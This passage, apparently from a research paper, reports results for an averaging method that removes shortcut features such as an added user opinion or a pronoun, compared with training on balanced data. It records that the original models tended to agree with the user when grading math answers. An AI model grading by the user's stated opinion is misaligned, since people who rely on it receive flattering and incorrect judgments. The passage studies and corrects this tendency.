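Averaging did nearly as well as training on balanced data, or better, in three of the four cases. It did much worse on math grading when the models were fine-tuned only on the label. Its probabilities were less accurate than those from balanced training in three of the cases. Without fine-tuning, averaging raised the math grading score from 0.113 to 0.609, so the original models already tended to agree with the user.

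The method needs no labeled data or training, and with equal weights it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities for the text. The shortcut and its possible values must be known, and an editor must be able to change the shortcut without changing the relevant content. This is possible for an added opinion or a pronoun, but not for word overlap in NLI, because changing which words the premise and hypothesis share usually changes their meaning.
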